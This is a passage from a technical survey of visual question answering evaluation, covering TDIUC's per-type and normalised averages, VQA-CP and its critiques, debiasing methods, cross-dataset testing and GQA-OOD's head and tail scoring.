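Kafle and Kanan chose the number of absurd questions, three for each of 122,218 images. In these two comparisons, the new averages therefore mainly correct an imbalance that they introduced themselves. The reversals show how easily one large question type can decide a ranking, but they are weaker evidence that the natural mix of questions had been misleading researchers about which model was better.

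The scores for individual question types are informative without averaging. Adding attention to MCB raised its accuracy on colour questions from 56.93 to 68.54 percent but changed its accuracy on sports questions by only 0.3 points. That makes sense, because naming the colour of a tie requires finding the tie. Kafle and Kanan had expected NMN to do well on questions that need step-by-step analysis, such as those about position, but it answered only 27.92 percent of position questions correctly, against 33.34 percent for MCB. They suggest that the program that splits questions into steps may be the cause. In a question about "the man on the far left", it dropped the man and parsed "left" as the past tense of "leave".

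### What absurd questions measure

Kafle and Kanan made absurd questions by listing objects missing from an image and finding questions about those objects elsewhere in TDIUC, excluding yes/no and counting questions. "What color is the bear?" is absurd for a photograph with no bear, and the right answer is "does not apply", but the same question can be genuine for another image.

Absurd questions were meant to force models to use the image. But a model can do very well on them without it, because a question that appears among the absurd ones is absurd more often than not. The blind baseline answered 96.71 percent of them correctly, more than any of the four models compared above, but only 6.77 percent when the same questions were genuine. On these genuine questions, a simple linear classifier with access to the image scored 34 percent, MCB 62.44 percent and MCB-A 68.83 percent.

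Accuracy on the genuine versions is therefore the informative number, and none of the averages isolates it. MPT treats "absurd" as one more question type, so a model that answers "does not apply" too often gains accuracy on that type but loses accuracy on others. When Kafle and Kanan trained the linear classifier without absurd questions, its accuracy on activities rose from 24 to 49 percent, and its mean over the eleven types other than "absurd" rose from 51.45 to 57.03. For MCB, the same change raised that mean by only about 2 points, from 64.1 to 66.1.

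Such comparisons are easy to misread because removing a question type also changes the average. Mishra, Anand and Guha (2020), in *CQ-VQA*, tested a model that first predicts the question type and then chooses among that type's answers. Its arithmetic MPT was 72.08 percent with absurd questions and 68.69 without, and they took the drop as a sign that language priors affect the model. But the model had scored 100 percent on absurd questions, and removing that score alone lowers the average to 69.5, which accounts for about three quarters of the drop.

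### When every answer counts equally

Normalising over answers lowers some of the highest scores dramatically. These are MCB-A's results, in percent:

| Question type | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 92.77 | 75.38 |
| Scene | 93.06 | 38.53 |
| Object recognition | 85.54 | 23.22 |
| Colour | 68.54 | 49.40 |
| Counting | 51.01 | 20.80 |
| Position | 35.40 | 10.76 |

MCB-A seems to have almost solved scene recognition until its score is normalised to count every answer equally. Five answers cover over 80 percent of the scene questions, and MCB-A does well on those. Its accuracy on the others can be estimated. Always giving the most common answer earns a normalised score of 2.08 percent on scenes. That strategy gets one answer entirely right and all others wrong, so the test must contain about 48 different answers. Even if MCB-A were always right about the top five,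 its average on the other 43 would be only about 31 percent.

MLP is affected more. Its overall accuracy of 81 percent is 18 points above the blind baseline's, but its harmonic N-MPT is only one point higher. On three question types (other attributes, position and object uses), its normalised accuracy is below the blind model's.

Kafle and Kanan treat a large gap between the two accuracies as a sign that a model relies on the answer distribution. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a rare answer can also be hard in itself. A model has seen fewer examples of it, and the thing it names may be small or easily confused with something common. (Work on open-vocabulary video question answering, discussed below, also averages over answers.)

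N-MPT also removes only part of the language prior. A model no longer gains by always giving a type's most common answer, but it can still gain by guessing from the particular words of a question. The answers to presence questions are split exactly evenly between "yes" and "no", so normalising changes nothing. The blind baseline still gets 69.06 percent of them right, presumably because some objects are more often present than others when a question names them.

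Weighting question types equally has an odd effect here too. Normalised scores are naturally much higher on absurd questions, which have one possible answer, and presence questions, which have two, than on position questions, which have 1,300 in the full dataset. Giving the most common answer for each type earns an arithmetic N-MPT of 15.63 percent, and absurd and presence questions alone contribute 12.5 points of that.

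### Training on rare answers alone

Kafle and Kanan ran an experiment to find out whether rare answers are hard or whether models merely neglect them. They selected all questions whose answers occurred fewer than 1,000 times, which gave 46,590 for training and 22,065 for testing. They then trained one copy of MCB on the whole dataset and another on the rare-answer questions alone, and tested both on the rare-answer questions:

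| | Trained on all answers | Trained on rare answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 6.83 | 84.34 |
| Counting | 4.87 | 29.83 |
| Activity | 51.79 | 74.40 |
| Sport | 71.61 | 93.74 |
| Object recognition | 63.90 | 75.89 |
| Position | 25.16 | 29.59 |
| Overall accuracy | 38.55 | 50.11 |
| Arithmetic MPT | 37.66 | 51.61 |

The second model did better on every type, although it was trained on far less data. Kafle and Kanan conclude that MCB can learn rare answers but favours common ones because this maximises its overall accuracy.

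The results support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. A model trained only on rare answers never has to choose between a rare answer and a common one. TDIUC has 16 colour answers, so leaving out the common ones gives the model fewer to choose between. It can distinguish one rare colour from another without being able to tell either from red or white. This probably explains much of the very large gain on colour. On position, where hundreds of possible answers remain, the gain is only 4 points. A better test would train a model with extra weight on rare answers and then measure its accuracy on rare and common answers together.

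Kafle and Kanan also suggest that it may be useful to optimise a deployed system directly for N-MPT. Such a system would give rare answers more often than their frequency warrants, so it would probably be wrong more often in ordinary use. A developer might accept the extra errors if the rare cases mattered most.

### Balancing the presence questions

Kafle and Kanan balanced the data as well as the score for questions about whether an object is present. They generated as many questions with the answer "no" as with the answer "yes". For the "no" questions, they preferred absent objects related to those in the image. In a street scene, for example, a question about a missing truck is harder than one about a missing couch.

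A version of MCB-A trained on the 2015 VQA data and Visual Genome correctly answered 86.3 percent of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 11.2 percent of those whose answer was "no". The average of the two is 48.8 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. After training on TDIUC, the same design correctly answered 95.02 percent of the "yes" questions and 92.26 percent of the "no" questions.

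The model had clearly learned from the old data to say "yes". But the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from balance, because the new training data also contained several hundred thousand presence questions written with the same templates as the test questions. Training on the same number of questions from those templates, but with mostly "yes" answers, would separate the two effects.

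Kafle and Kanan did not propose extending this balancing to every question type. They considered it difficult and thought it would undermine the natural statistics of the world. Schwartz and Stanovsky later raised the same objection about natural statistics. A metric can instead give each answer equal weight while the data keep their natural frequencies.

### How much depends on 171 questions

Giving a type with 521 questions the same weight as one with 657,134 makes the average less statistically reliable. Every accuracy that Kafle and Kanan report for object uses matches, after rounding, a whole number of correct answers out of 171. This suggests that the test set contained 171 such questions, which fits a split of roughly 70% training and 30% test data.

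On that reading, MCB-A answered 60 of the 171 questions correctly (35.09 percent) and RAU answered 54 (31.58 percent). The six extra correct answers raise MCB-A's accuracy on this question type by 3.51 points and its arithmetic MPT by a twelfth of that, or 0.29 points. MCB-A leads RAU by only 0.09 points on arithmetic MPT, so RAU would have been ahead if MCB-A had answered two fewer of these questions correctly.

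A standard error shows how much a score would typically vary if the test used other questions of the same kind. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1−p)/n). MCB-A's standard error on object uses is 3.65 points, and this type alone contributes 0.30 points to the standard error of its arithmetic MPT. Including the other eleven types, assuming 30 percent of their questions are in the test set, brings the total to about 0.36 points, compared with 0.05 for overall accuracy.

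Both models answered the same questions, so the standard error of the difference between them could be smaller. It is smallest if RAU missed every question that MCB-A missed, plus the six extra ones. Even then, the object-use questions alone would give the difference a standard error of 0.12 points, more than the 0.09-point gap, so the two models are effectively tied on arithmetic MPT.

The harmonic mean depends even more on these questions. A small gain on type t raises the harmonic mean H by H²/(T × a_t²) times that gain, so low-scoring types have the most influence. For MCB-A, object uses have a weight of 0.25, three times their weight in the arithmetic mean, and the standard error from this type alone is 0.9 points. If RAU had also got 60 of the 171 right, its harmonic MPT would have risen from 59.0 to about 60.0, and MCB-A's lead would have shrunk by nearly two thirds.

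MCB-A's lead over RAU is still somewhat more secure on the harmonic mean than on the arithmetic mean. RAU would need ten more correct answers on object uses to overtake it on the harmonic mean. Without those questions, MCB-A still leads on the harmonic mean, 64.7 to 64.1, but trails on the arithmetic mean, 70.9 to 71.2.

MCB would still lead MLP if this question type were removed. MCB got 58 of the type's 171 questions right and MLP got 23, which accounts for 1.7 points of MCB's 4.9-point lead on arithmetic MPT. Averaged over the remaining types, the lead would be 3.5 points.

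Normalising makes the samples smaller still. By the same reasoning as for scenes, the 171 questions on object uses have about 82 different answers, or about two questions per answer. Many of the accuracies in the normalised score for this type must therefore be based on a single question. Reducing the type's standard error to half a point would take about 9,000 questions, and no template could generate questions of this type.

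### Who decides what counts as a type

Kafle and Kanan chose the twelve types to cover classical computer vision tasks and newer ones that need more reasoning. They argue for weighting the types equally because VQA research aims to build systems capable of many tasks, and a system that is expert at only one should not score well. This is a good reason to prevent common types from dominating the score, but it doesn't establish that twelve is the right number of types or that all twelve are equally important.

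In arithmetic MPT, one question about object uses has the same influence as about 1,260 questions about presence. That ratio follows from how many questions the volunteers wrote, and nobody argued for it. The boundaries between types are also debatable. Sport and activity recognition both ask what people are doing, but as separate types they make up a sixth of the score. If object uses are merged into "other attributes", RAU overtakes MCB-A on arithmetic MPT, 71.1 to 70.9, with every answer unchanged.

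One option is to publish an equal-weight average without ranking models by it. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compares models' judgements of city scenes with people's. It presents its average as "an interpretive summary rather than a leaderboard" and reports each dimension separately, alongside a measure of how much people agreed on it. A low score is less clearly the model's failure on a dimension where people disagree.

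If a system has a known purpose, its developer can weight the question types by how often users will ask each one, or by how much harm a wrong answer would do. Equal weights are easier to defend for a general research benchmark, where no such information exists, as long as small changes to the list of types don't change the conclusions.

### Later results on TDIUC

*Accuracy vs. Complexity* (Farazi, Khan and Barnes, 2020) also found that the best method changed with the metric when it compared eight ways of combining image and question features. MFH had the highest overall accuracy (84.3 percent), Block had the highest arithmetic MPT (68.9) and harmonic MPT (61.1), and MLB had the highest arithmetic N-MPT (65.3). The MLB result needs caution because the next best score was 55.6 and MLB led on none of the other averages.

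C-MLP, which joins the two sets of features and passes them through a small network, came second on overall accuracy (84.0) but sixth on harmonic MPT (57.4). MCB rose from seventh (81.9) to second (60.5). Farazi and colleagues concluded that C-MLP generalises less well and has more trouble with questions that require reasoning, such as those on object uses and relative position.

Almost all of the difference in harmonic MPT between C-MLP and MCB comes from questions about object uses. C-MLP scored 26.3 percent on them and MCB scored 35.0, a difference of about 15 questions if the test set again had 171 of them. If C-MLP had matched MCB on these questions, its harmonic MPT would be 60.1, nearly the same as MCB's. This gap is some evidence that C-MLP does worse on questions about object uses, but it is weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning.

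The same cause explains a reversal in the results that Mishra and colleagues compiled. QTA, a model that uses the question type to guide its attention, scored higher than MCB-A on overall accuracy (85.03 to 81.86) and arithmetic MPT (69.11 to 67.90) but lower on harmonic MPT (60.08 to 60.47). If QTA had matched MCB-A on questions about object uses, its harmonic MPT would have been 61.1, higher than MCB-A's. Mishra and colleagues' own model outscored both on most question types and came first on all three measures.

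Some researchers have since dropped overall accuracy for TDIUC. *Improved RAMEN* (Gamage and Lim, 2021) reports only arithmetic MPT and averages it with the scores on eight other datasets. Reporting MPT alone prevents the absurd questions from dominating the score, but it also hides the cases where MPT and overall accuracy disagree.

### Both averages in benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a guide to vision-language models, most VQA benchmarks still report a single accuracy figure. Some recent work also averages accuracy over question types or answers, which sometimes changes the ranking of models.

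Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Microscopic Plant Image Understanding*, report both for their benchmark PlantMicro. It has eight recognition tasks, such as naming the type of microscope, the plant species or the resin that holds the sample. Their "micro" accuracy is overall accuracy, and their "macro" accuracy is the mean over the eight tasks. Three of the models, in percent:

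| | Overall (micro) | Mean over tasks (macro) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.07 | 62.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.12 | 63.08 |
| GPT-5 | 60.56 | 56.79 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on one average, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash leads on the other, macro accuracy. Wei and colleagues name Flash the best model overall because of its macro accuracy, but then choose Pro as the best closed model for a follow-up experiment.

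The difference in macro accuracy is only 0.15 points, and it has the same weakness as the gap between MCB-A and RAU. Nearly all the scores for identifying resins are consistent with a test containing 81 such questions. If it did contain 81, each correct answer adds 0.15 points to macro accuracy, as much as the whole difference, and Flash got four more of them right than Pro.

A reversal further down the table is more reliable. CLIP-ViT/16, an older model that matches images to captions, beats LLaVA-Next-13B on micro accuracy (44.07 to 39.63 percent) but loses on macro accuracy (34.49 to 41.20 percent). CLIP-ViT/16 is far better at recognising the type of microscope (83 percent to 49 percent) and worse at all seven other tasks, although its 2.4-point deficit on organelles is small enough to be due to chance.

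The reversal remains without the resin questions, at 37.5 to 40.0. Here the two averages reflect a real difference between a model with one strong skill and a model with several moderate ones.

*BOS Summary* (2026) reports accuracy alongside macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) and recall (how often it gives that answer when it should). According to the paper, macro-F1 matters most for the yes/no test POPE, where a model can favour one of the two answers. In ordinary multiple-choice tests, macro-F1 averages over the option letters, so it can reveal a preference for option A but gives no extra weight to rare objects or colours.

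The choice of average can also have almost no effect on rankings. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *OVEarth-Bench*, tested 49 models on a related task, marking the part of a satellite image that a phrase describes. They averaged the scores separately over phrases, marked targets and object categories. The three rankings had correlations of at least 0.994 with one another, and the same model came first in each. Scores on simple phrases ranged from 0.25 to 38.75 percent, so few pairs of models were close enough for a change of weights to reverse their order.

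The choice of categories had a larger effect. When the researchers ranked models on random sets of five of the benchmark's 172 categories, the ranking typically had a correlation of 0.84 with the full ranking and kept only three of the top five models. With 50 categories, the correlation rose to 0.98, but one of the top five was still typically missing.

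## VQA-CP: giving the test different answer frequencies from the training data

Averaging over question types and answers changes how a model is scored, but the test data still resemble the training data, so patterns learned from the training questions still help. VQA-CP ("changing priors") removes that help by making the answer frequencies for each question type differ between training and test. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution (OOD) test because its questions and answers are distributed differently from those in the training data.

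### How the re-split works

In 2018, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, reorganised existing questions instead of collecting new ones. They made VQA-CP v1 from the 2015 dataset and VQA-CP v2 from VQA v2, in the same way:

1. They pooled the training and validation questions.
2. They grouped questions that had both the same opening words and the same reference answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question belongs to another group.
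3. They went through the groups and put each one in the test set, unless it was already in the training set.
4. After each step, they looked for the unassigned group that best covered words found in the test groups but not yet in the training groups, and put it in the training set.
5. They stopped when the test set held about a third of the data, and the remaining groups went into training.

Step 4 gives a model the chance to learn the words it will need. Apart from words like "is" and "the", 99 percent of the words in the VQA-CP v2 test questions also occur in the training questions. Nearly every test image also appears in training with other questions, because the pool contains about 123,000 images, of which 121,000 appear in training and 98,000 in the test.

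"Tennis" is the most common training answer to questions that begin "What sport", while "skiing" is the most common test answer. No combination of a question's opening words and its reference answer appears in both the training and test data, which is a stricter rule than changing the frequencies. Giving the most common training answer for each opening therefore never matches the reference answer, but it still scores 8.76 percent on VQA-CP v2 because annotators disagree and the VQA score gives some credit for minority answers.

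### How far the models fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model twice, once on the ordinary split of VQA v2 and once on VQA-CP v2. SAN is a network that applies attention to the image in two steps. Scores are in percent:

| | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the opening | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
| Simple network with image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
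| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

MCB still ranked first, but NMN overtook SAN. Accuracy fell by very different amounts depending on the type of answer. MCB fell from 77.9 to 41.0 percent on yes/no questions, worse than tossing a coin, and from 37.5 to 12.0 percent on number questions. On all other questions, it fell only from 51.8 to 40.6 percent.

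VQA-CP is meant as a diagnostic test. A model that recognises black in the image should be able to answer "black" even if "white" was the usual answer in training. The scores don't estimate how well a model would serve users, because answer frequencies seldom reverse in real use.

Agrawal and colleagues also built GVQA, a model with two separate parts. One recognises objects and attributes in the image without access to the question's opening words, and the other uses the question to predict the kind of answer needed, such as a colour. For a yes/no question, GVQA extracts what needs to be checked and tests whether it is in the image. GVQA scored 31.30 percent on VQA-CP v2, 6.3 points more than SAN, the model it is based on. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35 to 57.99 percent. Accuracy on "other" questions rose by only 0.4 points. On ordinary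 VQA v2, GVQA scored 3.8 points less than SAN.

### Taking the language prior out during training

Later methods mostly kept the model's design and changed how it was trained. Each adds a component that predicts the answer from the question alone, uses it during training to account for whatever can be predicted that way, and removes it before the test.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, used a question-only branch as the helper:

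1. The main model sees the image and the question and gives every possible answer a score.
2. The branch sees only the question and gives every answer a number between 0 and 1, called a mask.
3. The program multiplies the scores by the mask and calculates the loss (the size of the error that training tries to reduce) from the result.
4. A second loss trains the branch to predict answers from the question alone.
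5. After training, the researchers remove the branch.

Suppose most bananas in the training data are yellow, so the branch favours "yellow". In the paper's example of a yellow banana, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.94, and the loss drops from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from this example. For a green banana, the mask lowers the probability of the right answer and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so the main model learns more from it.

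RUBi raised the accuracy of Cadene and colleagues' own model on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46 to 47.11 percent. Accuracy rose from 42.85 to 68.65 on yes/no questions and from 12.81 to 20.28 on number questions, but barely changed on "other" questions (43.20 to 43.18). The published scores imply that yes/no questions make up about 29 percent of the test, so those questions account for about 7.5 of the 8.65 points gained. With UpDn, a widely used attention model, RUBi lowered accuracy on "other" questions from 46.05 to 39.61.

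Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a simpler helper that sees only which of 65 openings a question has, so it amounts to a table of training frequencies. If b is the helper's probability for an answer and p is the main model's, their "bias product" trains the main model on the combination

p̂ ∝ p × b.

In the earlier example of the blurred photograph, the image favours "frisbee" by two to one, and the training frequencies favour "tennis" by eight to one. Because the helper supplies the factor of eight, the main model only has to learn the factor of two. The main model is used alone in the test, so it answers "frisbee".

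This works neatly only if the opening and the rest of the evidence are independent once the answer is known, and that is often untrue. The bias product scored 39.93 percent on VQA-CP v2, against 39.18 for the same model trained normally. Clark and colleagues therefore let the main model decide how far to trust the helper on each question:

p̂ ∝ p × b^g,

where the model calculates g, which is never negative, from the image and question. With g = 1 this "learned mixin" is the bias product, and with g = 0 the helper has no effect. For a picture with two animals and the question "How many animals?", g was 5.61, because "2" is the usual answer. For a picture with 17 birds, it was 0.17.

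The learned mixin scored 48.69 percent. However, the model can bypass the method by setting g to zero and absorbing the language prior into p. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty when the helper's contribution is spread evenly over the answers, as it is when g is zero. This version, learned mixin +H, scored 52.05 percent.

### Guessing the opposite of the training answer

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney and colleagues, including Kafle and Kanan, who built TDIUC, argued that much of this progress was illusory. They presented VQA-CP as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They objected to three common practices.

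Many methods depended on knowing how the test was built. For questions with the same opening, the answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training. Anything that pushes a model away from common training answers therefore raises its score, even if the model uses the image no better than before.

Most researchers also tuned their methods on the test set, because VQA-CP has no separate validation set. Clark and colleagues tuned the strength of their penalty this way, and acknowledged it as an important caveat. Tuning on the test set does more harm than usual in an OOD test, which is supposed to simulate a shift that nobody knows in advance.

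To show that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers trained and tested a second copy of the model on VQA v2. Answers are more evenly distributed in VQA v2, so a method that works by inverting answer frequencies has less to invert and smaller side effects.

To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately crude methods. One guesses at random according to the training frequencies for the question's opening. Another inverts those frequencies, so that the rarer an answer was in training, the more often it gives that answer. A third trains UpDn normally and then forbids whatever answer it ranks first. The last trains UpDn on extra copies of the questions paired with the wrong images, and penalises it for favouring the right answer to them. The group also held out 8,000 training questions to measure performance on data like the training data. All figures are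 percentages:

| | Held-out training data | VQA-CP v2 test | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, training frequencies | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Random guessing, inverted frequencies | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| UpDn | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| UpDn, first choice forbidden | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| UpDn, wrong images, strong penalty | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |
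| RUBi | – | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 |
| Learned mixin +H | – | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |

Inverted guessing, which uses only the first few words of the question and no image, beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Its overall score was also slightly higher than GVQA's.

The construction of VQA-CP explains why. If all the questions with a certain opening and the answer "yes" are in training, "no" is practically the only answer left for that opening in the test. For number questions, the guesser dropped the rarest answers and chose only among 1, 2 and 3, so it was often right by luck. For "other" questions, it chose among about 1,100 answers and was almost never right.

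Teney and colleagues point out that a simple classifier can tell the three kinds of question apart more than 99 percent of the time, so one could use inverted guessing for the yes/no and number questions and a real model for the rest. With the best "other" score they report, 48.06 percent, this combination would reach about 58 percent overall, higher than any score in the table.

Retraining hid much of the accuracy loss from the method that uses wrong images. With a strong penalty, the method lost 10.5 points on the held-out training data, but it appeared to lose only 2.7 when the researchers retrained it on VQA v2, as was customary.

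Some gains on VQA-CP remain meaningful despite the critique. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on "other" questions, a milder penalty raised the test score from 45.96 to 47.95 percent but lowered the held-out score from 59.14 to 56.89, which looks more like a trade-off than an improvement. Gradient supervision, which learns from near-identical examples with different answers, raised both scores by about 1.4 points. Gains of this size probably reflect the field's progress better than the jumps of 8 to 13 points in overall accuracy.

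Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and concentrating on "other" questions, which are harder to game. A model can still benefit from avoiding familiar answers to these questions, because the right answer in the test was never the reference answer for questions with the same opening in training.

### Directing attention to random parts of the image

Another family of methods tried to make models base their answers on the right parts of the image. HINT and SCR use records of which regions people consider relevant to a question, and train the model so that those regions influence its answer most. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points, and their developers took this as evidence that the models were using the image better.

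Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested that explanation by giving the methods bad directions. In one version they reversed the importance of the regions, so that training favoured the irrelevant ones. In two others they drew the importance at random, either once or afresh in every pass through the data. Test accuracy on VQA-CP v2, in percent:

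| Regions favoured in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training helps by making the model fit its training data less closely, so that it loses some of the language prior. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0 percent to 73.9 with HINT and 75.9 with SCR. They then tried a cruder method, which also trained the model to give every answer a score of zero on 1 percent of the questions. This model reached 48.9 percent on the test set without any information about regions.

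HINT and SCR based more of their correct answers on relevant regions when people had supplied relevant directions about where to look, but the share was still only 30 percent for HINT and 20 percent for SCR. A higher OOD score alone doesn't show why a model improved, but comparing it with the score from a control that uses deliberately useless information can.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) partly defends these methods. The models receive a list of objects that a detector has found in the photograph, rather than the photograph itself, and the detector often misses or misnames the relevant object. In the paper's experiments on GQA, only 30 percent of the training questions came with all the relevant visual information. Directing a model to the right region cannot help much if the right object isn't in the list. That could explain why good directions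 did no better than random ones, but it doesn't show that the original gains came from directing models to the right region.

### Testing on a different dataset

Researchers can also create a shift without designing one, by training on one dataset and testing on another. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) did this with four datasets: VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. They used two models pretrained on images with captions, ViLBERT and ALBEF, and tested two versions of each, one that picks from a fixed list of answers and one that writes its own.

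These are the results for the version of ALBEF that writes its answers, after pretraining on 14 million images. Scores for training and testing on the same dataset are in bold:

| Tested on | Trained on VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | **72.09** | 50.33 | 33.39 | 34.44 |
| GQA | 50.10 | **64.24** | 23.64 | 22.80 |
| Visual Genome | 39.20 | 22.79 | **44.55** | 9.13 |
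| VizWiz | 19.81 | 12.50 | 12.25 | **47.14** |

Changing the training data always lowered accuracy. The smallest drop, 5.3 points, came from training on VQA v2 and testing on Visual Genome. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the models largely learn to solve a particular benchmark rather than to answer questions about images.

Some of the loss has more ordinary causes. A model that picks from the common answers in VQA v2 could score at most 43.6 percent on VizWiz, because the other answers are not on its list. A model also loses points under exact matching when it phrases an answer differently from the reference, such as "on table" instead of "table". Human judges accepted many answers that had been marked wrong automatically, and usually more of them when the training and test datasets differed. Their scoring narrowed the gap between testing on the same dataset and testing on a different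 one, but did not close it.

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether answer frequency mattered, using the answers that two datasets share. For each answer, they compared how much accuracy fell when the training data changed with how much rarer the answer was in the new training data. For the same type of ALBEF model, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.13 to 0.55, depending on the pair of datasets. Models therefore tended to lose more accuracy on answers that appeared less often in their training data, but frequency did not fully explain the losses.

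Even these correlations may be too high, because the researchers multiplied each answer's fall in accuracy by its number of test questions. An answer that is common in the test is usually common in the matching training data too, so both quantities tend to be large together. Individual errors are still consistent with the correlations. ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 often answered "2" to Visual Genome questions whose answer was "1".

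A model can't pass this kind of test by inverting the training frequencies, because nobody designed the test to invert them. But images, wording, answer style and answer frequencies all change together, so a low score can't be traced to any one of them. VQA-CP isolates one cause, the change in answer frequencies, but models can easily exploit that change. When Agrawal and colleagues also tested their models on VQA-CP, the same version of ALBEF fell from 72.1 percent on VQA v2 to 49.6. Without pretraining on captioned images, it fell from 61.4 to 36.6. Pretraining raised both scores substantially but only slightly narrowed the gap between them.

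### VQA-CP in 2025 and 2026

VQA-CP is still a standard test in research on reducing bias. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.33 percent on VQA-CP v2 using the pretrained model LXMERT, and also gives scores on VQA v2. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, test on both versions of VQA-CP. Their comparison excludes methods that add artificial training examples, on the grounds that changing the training distribution defeats the purpose of the benchmark.

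Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, use VQA-CP together with GQA-OOD, which scores rare answers separately. They found that counting questions behave differently from the rest. In UpDn, one internal signal weakens steadily as the answer increases, except that after training on VQA-CP v2, where "2" is very common, the signal is stronger for "2" than for "1". A helper given only the question cannot capture this distortion, because it arises on the image side. They therefore give counting questions a helper that also uses the image. They acknowledge that their method does worse on ordinary VQA v2.

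They study only models trained on the biased data, because they expect pretraining on massive data to reduce the bias in today's large models. VQA-CP cannot easily test such models anyway, because its creators controlled which answers appeared in training, and nobody can do that for a model already trained on much of the web. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of multimodal benchmarks, accordingly places VQA-CP in an earlier generation of tests, as a check for shortcuts.

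Newer tests of the same weakness check how models answer when an image conflicts with what they learned in training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. Leading models of the time averaged 17 percent accuracy. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tests five open models, including two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. In both Gemma models, a stronger expectation from the text was associated with fewer correct answers. Researchers can build these tests without controlling the training data, but they need a good idea of what a model's training would lead it to answer.

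## GQA-OOD: scoring rare answers separately from frequent ones

GQA-OOD reports accuracy on frequent and rare answers separately, using part of GQA, a dataset of generated questions with a smoothed answer distribution. It doesn't change how often each answer appears. VQA-CP does, making common training answers rare in the test set, so a model can score well just by avoiding them.

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) introduced GQA-OOD in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* They define an answer's rarity by the context of the question, so "red" is common when the question is about the colour of a rose but rare when it is about a violet.

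Models train on GQA's usual balanced training set. The benchmark's repository, *GQA OOD*, supplies separate files for the frequent and the rare answers, and GQA's own scoring program can read them. This design avoids several problems that Teney and colleagues found with VQA-CP. Researchers can test one trained model on both groups and tune it on a validation set that has its own rare answers. A model that avoids common answers might still gain on the rare ones, but its score on the frequent ones would visibly drop.

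### How the benchmark separates head from tail

Kervadec and colleagues selected the questions in three steps:

1. They started from GQA's question groups, such as all questions about objects on walls. The validation set has 132,062 questions in 36,832 groups.
2. They measured how unevenly the answers in each group are spread, using normalized entropy. This is the entropy described earlier, −Σ p log p, divided by log d, where d is the number of different answers in the group. The result is 1 if all answers are equally common and close to 0 if one answer dominates. They kept the groups that scored below 0.9.
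3. In each remaining group, they counted the questions for each answer and took the mean count, μ. An answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most α × μ, with α set to 1.2. The other answers form the head.

Dividing by log d makes groups with different numbers of answers comparable. In a group with two answers, a score below 0.9 means the more common answer is correct for over 68 percent of the questions.

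Kervadec and colleagues chose both 0.9 and 1.2 empirically. Because α is above 1, an answer slightly more common than its group's average still counts as rare. The tail of rare answers is therefore large, covering 1,063 of the 2,796 test questions (38 percent).

### The scores, worked through for one group

The benchmark has three accuracy scores. Acc-all covers all the selected questions, acc-head those whose right answer is in the head, and acc-tail those whose right answer is in the tail. Take an invented group of 20 questions about the colour of roses:

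| Right answer | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 9 |
| White | 4 | 2 |
| Yellow | 3 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 |

The normalized entropy is 0.77, so the group qualifies. The mean count is 20/4 = 5 and the cut-off is 1.2 × 5 = 6. Red is the head, and the other three colours are the tail.

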